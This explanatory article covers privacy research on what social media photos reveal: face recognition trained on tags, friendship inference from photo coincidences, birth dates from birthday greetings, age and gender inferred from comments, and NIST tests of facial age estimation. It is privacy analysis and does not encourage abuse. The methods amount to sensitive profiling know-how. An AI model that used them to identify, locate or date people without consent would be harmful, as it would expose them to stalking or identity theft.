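The experiment also drew attention because people have little control over tagged pictures of themselves. IAPP (2012), the website of an association of privacy professionals, quoted the researchers' warning that users cannot control how widely such a picture spreads, because it belongs to someone else. Tagging can also enlarge the audience. According to Darwish and Ghazinour, if Mia shares a picture only with her friends and tags Joanna, Joanna's friends can see it too.

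Tagged photos can be used as evidence in court. The blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011) discusses a US case in which Facebook photos of a mother drinking were used as evidence against her. She was taking medication for bipolar disorder, and her psychologist had advised her not to drink. She objected that she had never given permission for the photos to appear in this way. The court said the law did not require her permission for someone to take her picture, post it or tag her in it.

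### Recognising people in untagged photos

Darwish and Ghazinour rank photos by how much they reveal, placing those with tags but no faces above those with faces but no tags, because only a tag leads to a profile. This ranking makes sense for a stranger looking at a single picture, but less so for a program that can recognise faces, which may already have matched the face to a name using tags on other photos.

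Each tagged face gives a face recognition program a named example. The program converts the face into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and does the same for every face in a new photo. If two lists are similar enough, it identifies both faces as the same person. Ten friends who each tag Joanna once give the program ten examples of her face, in different lighting and from different angles, without intending to.

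Facebook used face recognition for Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for people in newly uploaded photos. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2011) complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Facebook had turned its users' photos into an identification system under its sole control, without their knowledge or consent. From December 2011, Facebook let users decide whether other people received suggestions to tag them, according to Consumer Reports' *In re Facebook, Inc* (2019), a later complaint to the same commission. Facebook shut the system down in 2021, but anyone else with enough tagged photos can use the same technique.

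Even when a face is hidden, a program may recognize the person by comparing hair, build and clothing across several photos. Suppose Mia's concert album includes one clear, tagged photo of Joanna in a green coat and another in which someone has blurred her head. Because the coat, hair and date match, the program can infer that both photos probably show the same person and apply Joanna's name to the second. Clothing is much less useful for matching photos taken a year apart.

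Recognition software adds links to the photo-tag network that nobody created by tagging. If a program finds Joanna in the background of a stranger's holiday photo, it can connect her to the people in the foreground. A wrong match adds a false link, which can distort estimates of her age or home town.

### Relationships and coincidences

Shoshitaishvili, Kruegel and Vigna (2015), in *Portrait of a Privacy Invasion*, note that a picture can show that someone attended an event or met a particular person, and that controlling who sees it has become harder. They are most concerned about a single person or organization with access to many pictures. One photo of Joanna with a man at a party reveals little about their relationship, but forty photos of the two of them, taken over two years and posted by six different people, reveal more.

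Photos can reveal a relationship between two people who never appear in one together. Jon Kleinberg, Dan Huttenlocher and other researchers at Cornell University compared where and when people had taken the photos they posted online. Two people were very likely to be socially connected if they had taken photos in about the same place at about the same time on as few as three occasions, each at a different time and place, according to *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010).

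Even three coincidences can be strong evidence that two users are friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair of users in 10,000 are friends, and that any given coincidence has a 50% probability for friends and a 1% probability for strangers. If the coincidences are treated as independent, three of them raise the probability that a pair are friends from 0.01% to about 93%.

| Coincidences | Friends | Strangers | Chance that the pair are friends |
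|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.0001% | 93% |

The middle columns give the probability of seeing that many coincidences for each kind of pair. After one coincidence, the two people are still almost certainly strangers, because pairs of strangers far outnumber pairs of friends. After three, they are very probably friends. Real coincidences are less independent than these probabilities imply. Two strangers who work in the same building or support the same football team will often take photos in the same places, so three coincidences at one stadium should be treated as much weaker evidence of friendship than three at unrelated places.

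### How many photos friends hold

People are often unaware of how many photos their friends have shared. The 605 people who installed Rauber's app had an average of 111 photos on Facebook (67,209 in total) and 205 friends. If their friends had as many photos on average, each participant's friends would together have had roughly 23,000.

This figure is probably too high, because the participants seem to have been unusually keen on photos. They tended to tag about twice as many friends as tagged them. Across a whole network, the average number of people a user tags equals the average number who tag that user, since every tag links a tagger to a person tagged. The participants must therefore have tagged more than most people do, unless the app missed many of the tags that others had added. But even a quarter of 23,000 pictures is far more than anyone is likely to look through, and only some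 of them would show the participant.

About 58% of participants had at least one album that anyone could see. Darwish and Ghazinour studied 200 Facebook users from 15 countries and found that those under 30 revealed twice as many faces and tags in their photos as older users did. Many users in the same study posted plenty of faces but no tags, so a network built only from tags would miss much of their social life.

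### Hashtags

Joanna's friends can tag her in a photo without her help, whereas a hashtag is a word that the person posting the photo chooses to describe it. Hashtags often name a place, an event or a hobby, and they make the photo easy for strangers to find.

The photo-sharing site Flickr has long had keywords that work like hashtags without the # sign. In *Mining User Home Location and Gender from Flickr Tags*, Popescu and Grefenstette used them to infer where people lived and whether they were men or women, and tested their methods on 30,000 people from six countries. Place names are the obvious clue to location, but many are ambiguous. "Paris", for example, could refer to the city in France or the one in Texas. Landmarks can help to identify the right city, as when "Eiffel Tower" appears alongside "Paris".

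The places named in a user's photo tags may not include where they live, because people take a lot of pictures on holiday and may never label one taken at home. The dates of the photos can therefore matter as much as the tags. A user with 50 photos from Barcelona, all taken in one week in August, is probably a tourist, while 20 photos from Leeds spread over a year are better evidence of a home.

Hashtags may also help reveal friendships. *Everything About You* (2020) describes a method for inferring friendships on Instagram from photos, captions, hashtags and locations. Two people who use the same rare hashtag, such as one invented for a wedding, have probably been to the same event, but sharing a common hashtag such as #food isn't evidence of any particular connection.

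Photos seem to reveal more about a user's age and gender than their tags do. *Is a picture really worth a thousand words?* classified Instagram users by age and gender, using both the tags on their posts and the objects visible in their images. The models reached F1-scores of up to 88% for age and 74% for gender. Objects influenced the results significantly more than tags did, although the paper accepts the common assumption that tags represent an image's content. One possible reason is that people choose hashtags partly to attract viewers, whereas a school bag or a pushchair may appear in a photo only because it was there. People who post photos without hashtags therefore still provide the stronger evidence of their age and gender.

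### Tagging on Facebook now

Facebook still makes much of this evidence easy to find. According to the social media company MeetEdgar, a personal profile has a "Photos of you" section that collects images tagged with the owner, whoever uploaded them. A visitor who can see this section doesn't need to search each friend's albums.

Users can choose to approve tags before the photos appear on their profile. ITPro's *Facebook finally gets photo privacy message* reported that when Facebook introduced approval, it applied automatically to tags from non-friends, but users had to switch it on for tags from friends. The default therefore didn't cover the people most likely to have photos of them. Block Party's *Hidden risks*, a guide from a company that sells privacy tools, still tells readers to enable the review setting and to allow at least 30 minutes to find the settings and check their existing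 tags.

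## Birthday posts, birthday pictures and friends' comments

Friends' ages and photo tags usually give an age that is off by a few years, but a birthday post can give the exact date of birth. The posting date supplies the day and month, and if the post also states an age, one subtraction supplies the year:

birth year = year of the post − stated age

Suppose that on 14 June 2026 Mia posts a picture of her friend Joanna behind a cake, with candles in the shape of a 2 and a 7. Since 2026 − 27 = 1999, Joanna's date of birth is 14 June 1999. The words "happy 27th" or a pair of number balloons would give the same date.

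An age without a birthday only narrows the date of birth to a one-year range. If Joanna's profile gave only her age, 27, on that day, she could have been born on any day from 15 June 1998 to 14 June 1999. A birthday greeting that doesn't mention an age gives the day and month but not the year. Other evidence can help estimate the year. For New York users with enough former classmates among their friends, for example, Dey and colleagues could estimate the birth year to within two years on average.

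An old birthday post also reveals a birth year as well as a recent one does. "Happy 18th" from June 2017 gives a birth year of 1999, as does the cake from 2026. Joanna's friends congratulate her every year, and a single mention of her age in any of those messages is enough to work out when she was born.

### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the post is about the right person, appeared on the right day, states the true age and shows a recent picture. Each of these invented posts tags Joanna and yields a wrong date of birth.

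| Post | Calculated date of birth | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2026: "Sorry I'm late, happy 27th!" | 17 June 1999 | Late greeting |
| 14 June 2026: "Happy 21st, again" | 14 June 2005 | Joke |
| 3 May 2026: Joanna beside a cake with six candles | 3 May 2020 | Her nephew's party |
| 14 June 2026: old photo of a cake with an 18 on it | 14 June 2008 | Re-posted picture |

The late greeting puts her birthday only three days off, which hardly matters for estimating her age but would matter to someone trying to answer a bank's security question. The joke makes her seem six years too young, and the old photo nine. Re-posted photos are a particular problem because friends like to post old pictures on someone's birthday, so the day and month are right and the result looks plausible.

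*Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (Paplham and Franc, 2025) describes a method that estimates the year of a photo from the faces in it. If Joanna's friend Tom, who was born in 1998, looks about 19 in the cake photo, it was probably taken around 2017, when Joanna actually turned 18.

Comparing several posts also helps. "Happy 25th" in 2024 and "happy 27th" in 2026 both give a birth year of 1999, so the 2005 from the joke stands out as an error. Greetings that arrive every year in mid-June show that the party in May was someone else's. This works well for a person whose friends post often, but many people have too few greetings to compare. On Twitter, 56% of the accounts that received a birthday greeting during one study received only one.

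### Birthday greetings on Twitter

That study is Keküllüoğlu, Magdy and Vaniea's *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2021). Over 45 days between January and March 2019, they collected nearly 18 million public English-language tweets that contained both "happy" and "birthday". Most were retweets. They removed the retweets, tweets that mentioned nobody or more than one person, and greetings to accounts with Twitter's verified badge, which mostly belonged to public figures. About 2.8 million greetings to 724,000 accounts remained.

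To find stated ages, the researchers searched these greetings for numbers from 10 to 99. Only 2.8% contained one, and a two-digit number is not always an age. It can be the number on a football shirt, for example. They therefore took a random sample of 4,000 tweets with such numbers and had three paid workers judge whether each tweet disclosed the person's age, with the majority deciding. To check the workers' accuracy, they mixed in tweets they had already labelled and discarded the answers of any worker who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

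The workers judged that 82.9% of the numbers were ages, rising to 95.3% for numbers written like "30th" or "21st". The researchers applied the rates from the sample to the whole collection and estimated that the tweets revealed the ages of about 49,000 accounts (6.8% of those greeted), or more than 1,000 a day. The most common numbers were 18 and 21, followed by multiples of ten.

Nobody compared the resulting dates with the users' real dates of birth. The workers judged only whether a tweet seemed to state an age, so they could easily have accepted a joke and could not have spotted a late greeting. On the other hand, the search missed abbreviations such as "hbd" and greetings in other languages. The 49,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people had both a birthday and an age stated in these tweets, but some of the dates will be wrong.

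The 6.8% also covers only one birthday per account. If every account had an independent 6.8% chance of exposure each year, about half would be exposed after ten years. The real share is probably lower, since the same friends tend to write similar greetings every year, but an 18th, 21st or 30th birthday gives friends who don't usually mention age a reason to mention it.

Of 8,522 profiles the researchers checked, 83% showed nothing about a birthday and only 2.3% showed a birth year. Friends' greetings revealed the birth year of roughly three times that share of users.

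### Greetings to protected accounts

About 5,000 of the 49,000 accounts were protected, so only followers the owner had approved could read their tweets. This setting covers only the owner's own tweets. If Joanna protects her account and Mia tweets "happy 27th" at her from a public account, anyone can read Mia's tweet.

Protected accounts were only slightly less exposed than public ones: an estimated 5.7% had received a greeting that mentioned an age, compared with 7% of public accounts. Nearly 70% of the greetings to protected accounts were new tweets rather than replies, so the owners usually had not started the conversation.

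Many friends may not have realised who could see their posts. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues also asked 151 Twitter users in Britain and the United States who could see a tweet from a public account that mentioned a protected one. Only 38.4% correctly answered that everyone could, and the same share thought that only the protected user's followers could.

About 68% of the survey's respondents were comfortable with friends and family tweeting about their birthday, and 48% were still comfortable if the tweet included their age. Fewer than 5% said they would ask someone to remove a birthday tweet. When asked to name something bad that could happen if someone knew their birthday and age, 37% mentioned identity theft.

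People were similarly relaxed on Twitter. In a sample of birthday greetings to public accounts, two thirds got a like, retweet or reply from the recipient. About 44% got a reply, on average within three and a half hours. A quick "thank you" helps anyone working out a date of birth, because it suggests the greeting arrived on the right day.

The researchers' conclusion that users no longer regard their date of birth as sensitive goes too far. Slightly under half of the participants were comfortable with a tweet that included their age, and 38% said the age would make them less comfortable. Liking a friend's message is also polite, so a like doesn't show that the user is comfortable with the age in it. The researchers' practical advice is sounder. They recommend that banks, email providers and phone companies stop using dates of birth to verify identity, and that people keep their birthdays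 out of their passwords.

### Parents who post their children's birthdays

Unlike an adult, a small child can't ask a friend to delete a greeting, and the person who posts the picture is often a parent. *Children Seen But Not Heard* (Minkus, Liu and Ross, 2015) measured how often adults made children's pictures, names and birthdays public on Facebook and Instagram.

On Facebook, the researchers downloaded up to 20 of the most recent public photos for each of 2,383 adults in one American suburb. Software then estimated the age of every face. The researchers counted only faces estimated to be aged seven or under, because they had found by checking samples by hand that the software's labels became less reliable from eight upwards. Finally, a program searched the text around these photos for first names and the word "birthday".

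For Instagram, they took 1,089 accounts that used hashtags popular with parents and searched for "born" as well as "birthday".

| Accounts | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 2,383 | 1,089 |
| With a photo of a child | 807 | 1,089 |
| Also with a child's name | 365 | 689 |
| Also with a birthday | 50 | 292 |

Of the Facebook accounts with a photo of a child, 6% also revealed a birthday, compared with 27% of the Instagram accounts. Minkus and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Instagram making posts public by default. But the comparison is uneven because some of the hashtags they used to find the Instagram accounts were about children's birthdays, so they were bound to find many birthday posts. The extra search word also raised the Instagram figure.

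The counts for both networks are rough. Adults post pictures of nieces, pupils and friends' children as well as their own, and a name in a comment may belong to somebody else. The word "birthday" might refer to a grandmother's birthday, and a greeting for a child's birthday reveals the year of birth only if someone mentions the age. But the researchers looked at just a few recent public posts per account, so they must also have missed many children whose details appeared in older posts.

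Parents share much more with their friends than with the public. In a survey of 357 American parents with a child under 13, 82% had posted a picture of their child on Facebook, 77% had mentioned the child's name and 54% the birthday. Only 13% set their posts to public, but 36% had at least 200 Facebook friends. The parents rated their concern about their children's privacy at 3.8 out of 5 and about their own at 3.75.

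Posts like these reveal more when combined with other sources. The researchers deliberately chose Facebook users whom they could match to public records, which can add facts about the parents, and so about the household, that nobody mentioned online. Minkus and colleagues were particularly concerned that data brokers could start a profile in a child's first years and keep adding to it.

A child who was three in one of these pictures is now in her teens and may have her own account. If she entered a false birth year, a first-birthday post from her mother could still show the real one. Old family posts might therefore help a platform find under-age users. Meta already estimates ages from photos and videos to find children under 13, according to Quartz (2026).

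### What commenters write under a photo

Friends' comments on photos without a birthday cake also carry some information about the owner's age. Sanaz Eidizadehakhcheloo, Bizhan Alipour Pijani and colleagues tested how much in *Your Age Revealed by Facebook Picture Metadata*. Their program used the comments and the short photo descriptions that Facebook automatically generates for blind users, not the pictures themselves.

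The researchers collected 8,922 pictures, of which 6,184 had both a description and comments. They sorted the owners into four age bands: 18 to 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 40 and 40 to 50. Since a profile may contain pictures from many years, they assigned each picture to the owner's age band on the date it was published. Otherwise, a comment Joanna received as a student would have counted as evidence of how people write to a 27-year-old.

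To find out which words and emojis changed with age, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of ages and d is the difference between an age's positions in the two orderings. Suppose an emoji is most common in comments to 20-year-olds, followed by 30-, 25-, 35- and 40-year-olds. From youngest to oldest, the five ages have positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ranked from the rarest use of the emoji to the most common, the same ages have positions 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 4 and 16, which total 38, so r = 1 − 228 ÷ 120 = −0.9. The emoji tends to become rarer as the people receiving the comments get older, which makes it a useful clue to their age.

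Most of the accuracy came from the comments and emojis, which raised the AUC from 62% to 89%. The descriptions probably revealed little because they were too crude to distinguish between ages. Facebook's system could name only 97 things, such as "smiling", "tree", "car" and "selfie", according to Alipour Pijani, Imine and Rusinowitch (2020), in *Inferring Attributes with Picture Metadata Embeddings*.

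The researchers explain the comments by suggesting that people react differently to younger and older owners. Another possible explanation is homophily, the tendency to befriend people like oneself. Joanna's commenters are mostly in their twenties and write like people their age, whoever they are writing to. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations, but which one is right makes little difference to Joanna's privacy.

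### A later result that looks too good

The same group then built a more elaborate program, described in *Divide-and-Learn*, and tested it on 399,076 Facebook pictures with 686,859 comments. The program accounts for how a word's use varies with the person who receives it. For example, someone might write "miss you baby" under a woman's photo and "cray cray baby" under a man's, so the words around "baby" reveal more than "baby" alone.

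The program first gives every word a random list of 500 numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then describes each word by adding up the lists of the words that appear near it, so words with similar neighbours get similar descriptions. It does this separately for each of six age groups (20 to 25, 25 to 30 and so on up to 50), so "baby" can have six descriptions.

To infer Joanna's age, the program adds up the descriptions of all the words her commenters used. It does this six times, each time treating her as a member of a different group, and looks for the total most similar to those of users whose ages are known. The Facebook test used a standard machine-learning classifier for the final choice.

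The average AUC for the six groups was 95%. For people aged 35 to 40 it was 99%, compared with 77% with a standard way of describing words on the same data. An improvement that large is a reason for caution, and the test may be flawed. The researchers divided each person's photos into periods and treated each period as a separate user. They don't say whether they kept all of one person's periods together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, the program may have been tested on some of the same people it was trained on, and recognised them from the same friends making the same jokes rather than inferring their ages.

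The 3,813 people with known ages had chosen to make their ages public, and the age groups all fell between 20 and 50. The test therefore gives no evidence about teenagers or pensioners.

### Inferring gender from compliments

Comments can also reveal the gender of a picture's owner. In *Online Attacks on Picture Owner Privacy* (2020), Alipour Pijani, Imine and Rusinowitch inferred the gender of Facebook users from picture descriptions and comments with an AUC of 87% to 92%, depending on which of these were available. They ignored the owner's name and anything the owner had written, and assumed the commenters' genders were unknown.

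When a commenter wrote "bro", the owner was a man 95% of the time, and when a commenter wrote "beautiful", the owner was a woman 90% of the time. But 68% of the owners who received the word "gorgeous" were men, even though it means much the same as "beautiful". A program that replaced an unfamiliar word with a synonym could easily infer the wrong gender, so the researchers compared words partly by how Facebook commenters used them.

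Automatic descriptions of the photos also helped infer gender. When a photo was labelled "selfie", the user was a woman 81% of the time, and when it was labelled "beard", the user was a man 77% of the time. The other 23% were women, presumably posting photos of partners, fathers or friends.

Several clues from one photo can be weaker evidence than they seem. A selfie with the comment "beautiful" belonged to a woman 85% of the time, a lower rate than for "beautiful" alone. If men and women were equally common and the clues were independent, the rate would have been about 97%. Perhaps people call men beautiful more often under selfies than under other pictures.

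### Birthday greetings as training data

Birthday greetings can also expose the ages of people who never receive them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Your Age Is No Secret*, used greetings to find the ages of some Twitter users, then trained a program called MAIF to estimate other users' ages from what they wrote.

The researchers searched for tweets such as "happy 24th birthday" that mentioned one person, and kept those in which the sender and recipient followed each other, to exclude tweets asking a celebrity to congratulate somebody else. After removing people who were obviously not the stated age, they had 54,879 users and about 52 million of their tweets.

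MAIF looks for 10,000 common words and two-word phrases in a user's tweets from the past year. A phrase gets more weight if the user writes it often and few other people do. During training, the program learns which phrases go with which age class by making this total as small as possible:

total = prediction error + λ₁ × (size of the phrase weights) − λ₂ × (agreement within communities)

The second term keeps the program from relying on thousands of accidental patterns. The last term rewards it for placing people in the same age class if they belong to the same cluster of friends. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much these terms matter, and the researchers set both to 1. Once MAIF has learnt the weights, it needs only a new user's tweets, not data about their friends.

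The clusters are informative because Twitter friends were close in age. About 41% of pairs who followed each other were exactly the same age, compared with 14% of all possible pairs in the data.

The reported score was 81.4%, an F1-score averaged over five age classes according to their size. That average conceals very different results.

| Age class | Share of users | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 | 50.5% | 0.90 |
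| 19–22 | 37.6% | 0.82 |
| 23–33 | 7.6% | 0.18 |
| 34–45 | 2.2% | 0.01 |
| 46 and over | 2.1% | 0.04 |

MAIF worked well for people up to 22 and failed for nearly everyone older, including anyone of Joanna's age. Since the two youngest classes made up 88% of the users, the failures hardly affected the average. Weighted by the shares in the table, the five scores average 0.78, a little below the published figure. A method that always answered "14–18" would have been right for half of the users.

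The imbalance arose because friends state young people's ages in birthday greetings far more often than older people's. The data therefore contained few people over 30, although 47% of Twitter users were over 30 at the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers from the three youngest classes, the average was 0.76 and the score for 23- to 33-year-olds rose to 0.83. Their program could evidently recognise people in their late twenties once it had as many examples of them as of teenagers. The second test left out everyone over 33, so it is unclear how well the method would work for them.

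The researchers also tried to estimate users' ages from the known ages of their friends, as Dey and colleagues had done on Facebook. This scored only 0.49, because the average user had about one friend in the data. The users' own tweets were much more useful.

### Teenagers and adults on Instagram

Instagram users write less than Twitter users, but how they use the site can also reveal their age group. In *Teens are from Mars, Adults are from Venus*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2016) tried to tell teenagers from adults by their behaviour, such as how many photos they posted and how many likes and comments they received. Their program was right up to 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the better of two simple baselines. It was also right 76% to 81% of the time on a separate set of users found without using profiles, so its accuracy was not merely due to the quirks of one sample.

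The task was easier than it sounds because the teenagers were 13 to 19 and the adults 30 to 39. The study left out people in their twenties, such as 27-year-old Joanna. A program that can tell a schoolchild from a 35-year-old may still be unable to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, which a platform with a minimum age of 18 would need to do.

The follow-up study, *Is a picture really worth a thousand words?*, kept the ten-year gap because some of its age estimates were too imprecise to separate people just below 20 from people just above. Those estimates came from running face software on users' profile pictures.

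They then tested the program on 200 new users, half of them teenagers, using only lists of the objects that image software had found in their photos. It identified the right age group for 89% of them. People who saw ten of the listed objects for each user were right for 58%, only slightly better than chance.

Facebook's picture descriptions were also lists of objects, but they did much worse in the study of four age bands. An AUC isn't directly comparable with an accuracy, but there are good reasons to expect a large difference. The Instagram researchers used software that could sort images into thousands of categories rather than 97, and their program only had to distinguish between two groups at least ten years apart.

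## Estimating age from faces and bodies

Software can estimate Joanna's age from one clear photo of her face, without her name, her friend list or anything her friends have written. Most programs follow the same steps:

1. A face detector searches the picture and draws a box around each face.
2. The program finds the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and resizes the face so that these points always land in the same places. This is alignment, and it keeps a tilted head from affecting the result too much.
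3. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers. Its first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and curves, and later layers to combinations of them, such as creases around the eyes.
4. The last layers turn these numbers into an age, an age band or a probability for each possible age.

The network learns all this from photos of people of known age, by adjusting itself until its errors on them are small.

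Suppose a program gives Joanna a 20% chance of being 24, 40% of being 27, 30% of being 30 and 10% of being 36. Multiplying each age by its probability and adding up the results gives the estimate:

0.2 × 24 + 0.4 × 27 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 36 = 28.2 years

The probabilities also show how certain the age estimate is. A blurred photo might give the same estimate of 28.2, but with probabilities spread from ages 15 to 45.

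A face is most directly evidence of apparent age, which is the average age people would guess from looking at it. If viewers typically take Joanna for 24, an estimate of 24 matches her apparent age but is three years off her actual age. A program trained on photos labeled with people's guesses learns to repeat those guesses, including the mistakes. If the labels come from birth dates instead, the program can learn to correct mistakes that viewers commonly make, but it will probably still underestimate the age of someone who looks unusually young.

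Bodies also show age, especially in children, whose heads are large relative to their bodies. Maksim Kuprashevich and Irina Tolstykh's *MiVOLO* (2023) describes a program that uses the face and body together and can still estimate age when the face is hidden. This helps with social media photos, where people often look away or stand far from the camera. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can use the whole scene to estimate age.

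### NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conducts the most thorough independent tests of facial age estimation. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about eleven million photos with recorded ages from government files. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 programs as of an August 2025 update.

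On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest MAE fell from 4.3 years to 2.6, but no new program was more accurate than the 2014 leader on more than about two thirds of the photos.

Here are the MAEs, in years, of three of the stronger programs on two kinds of photo. Immigration offices took the "office" photos under controlled conditions, and border officers took the others with a webcam.

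| Developer | Photos | Boys 14–17 | Girls 14–17 | Men 18–30 | Women 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | Office | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Regula | Border | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Idemia | Office | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Idemia | Border | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Yoti | Office | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Yoti | Border | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

All three programs, and most of the others, were less accurate for girls and women. Errors also tended to grow with age, in some cases greatly. On the office photos, a program from Youverse had an MAE of 3.7 years for women aged 18 to 30 and 12.3 years for women over 50.

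Yoti had the lowest error in July 2025 for ages 13 to 16, which matter most to platforms with a minimum age of 13. Its chief executive put the error at 2.06 years, against 3.86 for the tenth-best developer, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Guessing 15 for everyone in this group would give an error of only about one year, but a platform would first have to know who is in the group, which is what it is trying to find out.

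NIST keeps adding new programs to its tests, so the leaders change. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the rankings also depend on which ages matter most, the people tested, the image resolution and the age threshold. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that it ranked first in NIST's tests even if its program is a poor choice for a particular service.

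### Telling 17 from 18

Even an MAE of two years is too large to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds reliably. Services with a minimum age of 18 therefore often set a higher threshold, commonly 25, and ask anyone who seems younger for other proof of age. In the office photos, Regula's program still estimated that 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 0.1% of 14-year-olds were 25 or older.

Lowering the threshold to 22 would let through almost 10% of 17-year-olds. Getting that share below 1% would require a threshold of 26, but higher thresholds inconvenience more adults. Even at 25, the program would ask about 13% of people aged 18 to 71 for further proof, if every age were equally common.

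The results behind these averages differ greatly between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Its East African group, for example, consists of people born in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan or Tanzania (NIST, 2026). The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom each of three programs estimated to be at least 25.

| Group | Regula | Innovatrics | Dermalog |
|---|---|---|---|
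| Girls, East Africa | 7% | 17% | 13% |
| Girls, East Asia | 1.3% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 2% | 2% | 31% |
| Boys, East Africa | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.2% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Innovatrics' program made this mistake about twelve times as often for East African girls as for East Asian girls. Dermalog's, an older program from 2023, did worst on Eastern European girls. The programs evidently don't share one simple weakness, such as trouble with darker skin, although some groups were small and the margins of error reach five percentage points.

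The gaps have narrowed since then. In February 2026, a new program from the company ROC had an MAE of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, the lowest of any program for both groups, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, a newer Dermalog program had the lowest rate of minors passing as 25 or older, at 1.7% (plus or minus 1 percentage point). Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest programs.

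### Why social media photos are harder

NIST's photos are far more uniform than the ones people post. In the office photos, everyone faces the camera against a plain background, without glasses. The other sets are police mugshots, visa photos from US consulates in Mexico, and the border photos, which come closest to snapshots. In the border photos, heads are often turned or faces poorly lit, and the eyes are only 38 pixels apart on average. But NIST excluded border photos in which software found more than one face, and its tests don't measure the effects of make-up or disguises.

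A profile picture may not show a face. In an older test that Cesare and colleagues describe, Jisun An and Ingmar Weber ran the face analysis service Face++ on the profile pictures of 346,050 Twitter users and found a detectable face for only 49%. Only 25% of the age estimates were within three years of the age stated in the user's profile, and 75% were within 11. That may have been worse than guessing the same age for everyone, which would have come within seven years for about 70% of the users in the 2010 Twitter sample. The two samples differ, so the comparison is loose. The software has improved a great deal since, but it still can't estimate a user's age from a picture with no person in it.

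Other profile pictures show several people. If Joanna's shows her with her nephew, a program may return two ages, 28 and 6, without indicating which is hers. Someone with access to more of her photos could look for the face that appears most often, or use photo tags to identify her. Faces at the back of a group photo also have few pixels. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported that NIST has published errors by the number of pixels between the pupils since January 2026, which should help show how much resolution affects accuracy.

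Filters that smooth the skin or enlarge the eyes presumably lower a program's age estimate, just as they make people look younger to a viewer. Much smaller changes can also affect the estimate. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the programs on a one-minute phone video of a team member. His estimated age varied even while he sat still, and more when he talked, smiled and frowned. It also tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

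The programs rarely reject a bad picture. Nearly all of them returned an age for almost every photo in NIST's tests, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that a neural network will process any grid of pixels, whatever it shows. A program without a separate quality check may therefore return an age for a cartoon character, reported to one decimal place.

### Correcting for the date of a photo

A facial age estimate refers to the day someone took the photo. To get the person's current age, one has to add the time since then:

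current age = estimated age in the photo + years since the photo

If Joanna is 27 in 2026 and a program estimates her age in a 2019 profile picture as 21, adding the seven years since the picture was taken gives 28, one year too high. Without this correction, the estimate would be 21, six years too low.

It is hard to find out when a photo was taken. A network usually shows when someone posted a photo, which may be long after they took it. If Joanna posted the 2019 picture in 2024, using the posting date would give 21 + 2 = 23. Cameras store the date in the image file, but many networks remove it from the copies they show. A visible event can help date the photo, as can Paplham and Franc's method, which uses the faces of other people in it.

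Old photos can even be an advantage, because programs estimate children's ages more accurately than adults'. In NIST's visa photos, the best early MAE for babies under one was about four months, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. A childhood picture with a known date, posted by Joanna's mother, could therefore reveal Joanna's current age more precisely than a new selfie.

### What more photos can and cannot fix

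Averaging estimates from several photos makes them more accurate, but only up to a point. Part of the error changes from photo to photo with the light, the angle and the person's expression. Another part stays the same, for example because someone looks older than she is. If b is this shared bias and σ is the standard deviation of the random part, each estimate equals the true age plus b plus a random error. Averaging n estimates leaves b unchanged but divides the variance of the random errors by n, provided they are independent. The mean squared error is then

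b² + σ²/n

Its square root gives the typical error in years. This is somewhat larger than the MAE because squaring gives more weight to large errors. For a bias of 2 years and a random error of 6 years, the results are as follows:

| Photos | b² + σ²/n | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2.8 |
| 36 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.2 |

Averaging the estimates from nine photos removes more than half of the error, but averaging even a million could not bring it below two years. Each estimate also needs to be corrected for the date of its photo before averaging, because photos from different years show the person at different ages.

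The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera nearly the same way each time. NIST bought 1,991 of these self-portraits, taken between the ages of 20 and 43, and ran the programs on them. From one day to the next, the estimates changed by between one and three years on average, depending on the program. Averaging the estimates would smooth out most of these jumps. But the first six programs NIST tested nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and averaging would not correct that.

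Nobody knows why the programs all made the same mistake. NIST suggests that something about his appearance may make him look older, or that the programs may react to something outside his face. Combining several programs wouldn't have corrected the error, because they all made it.

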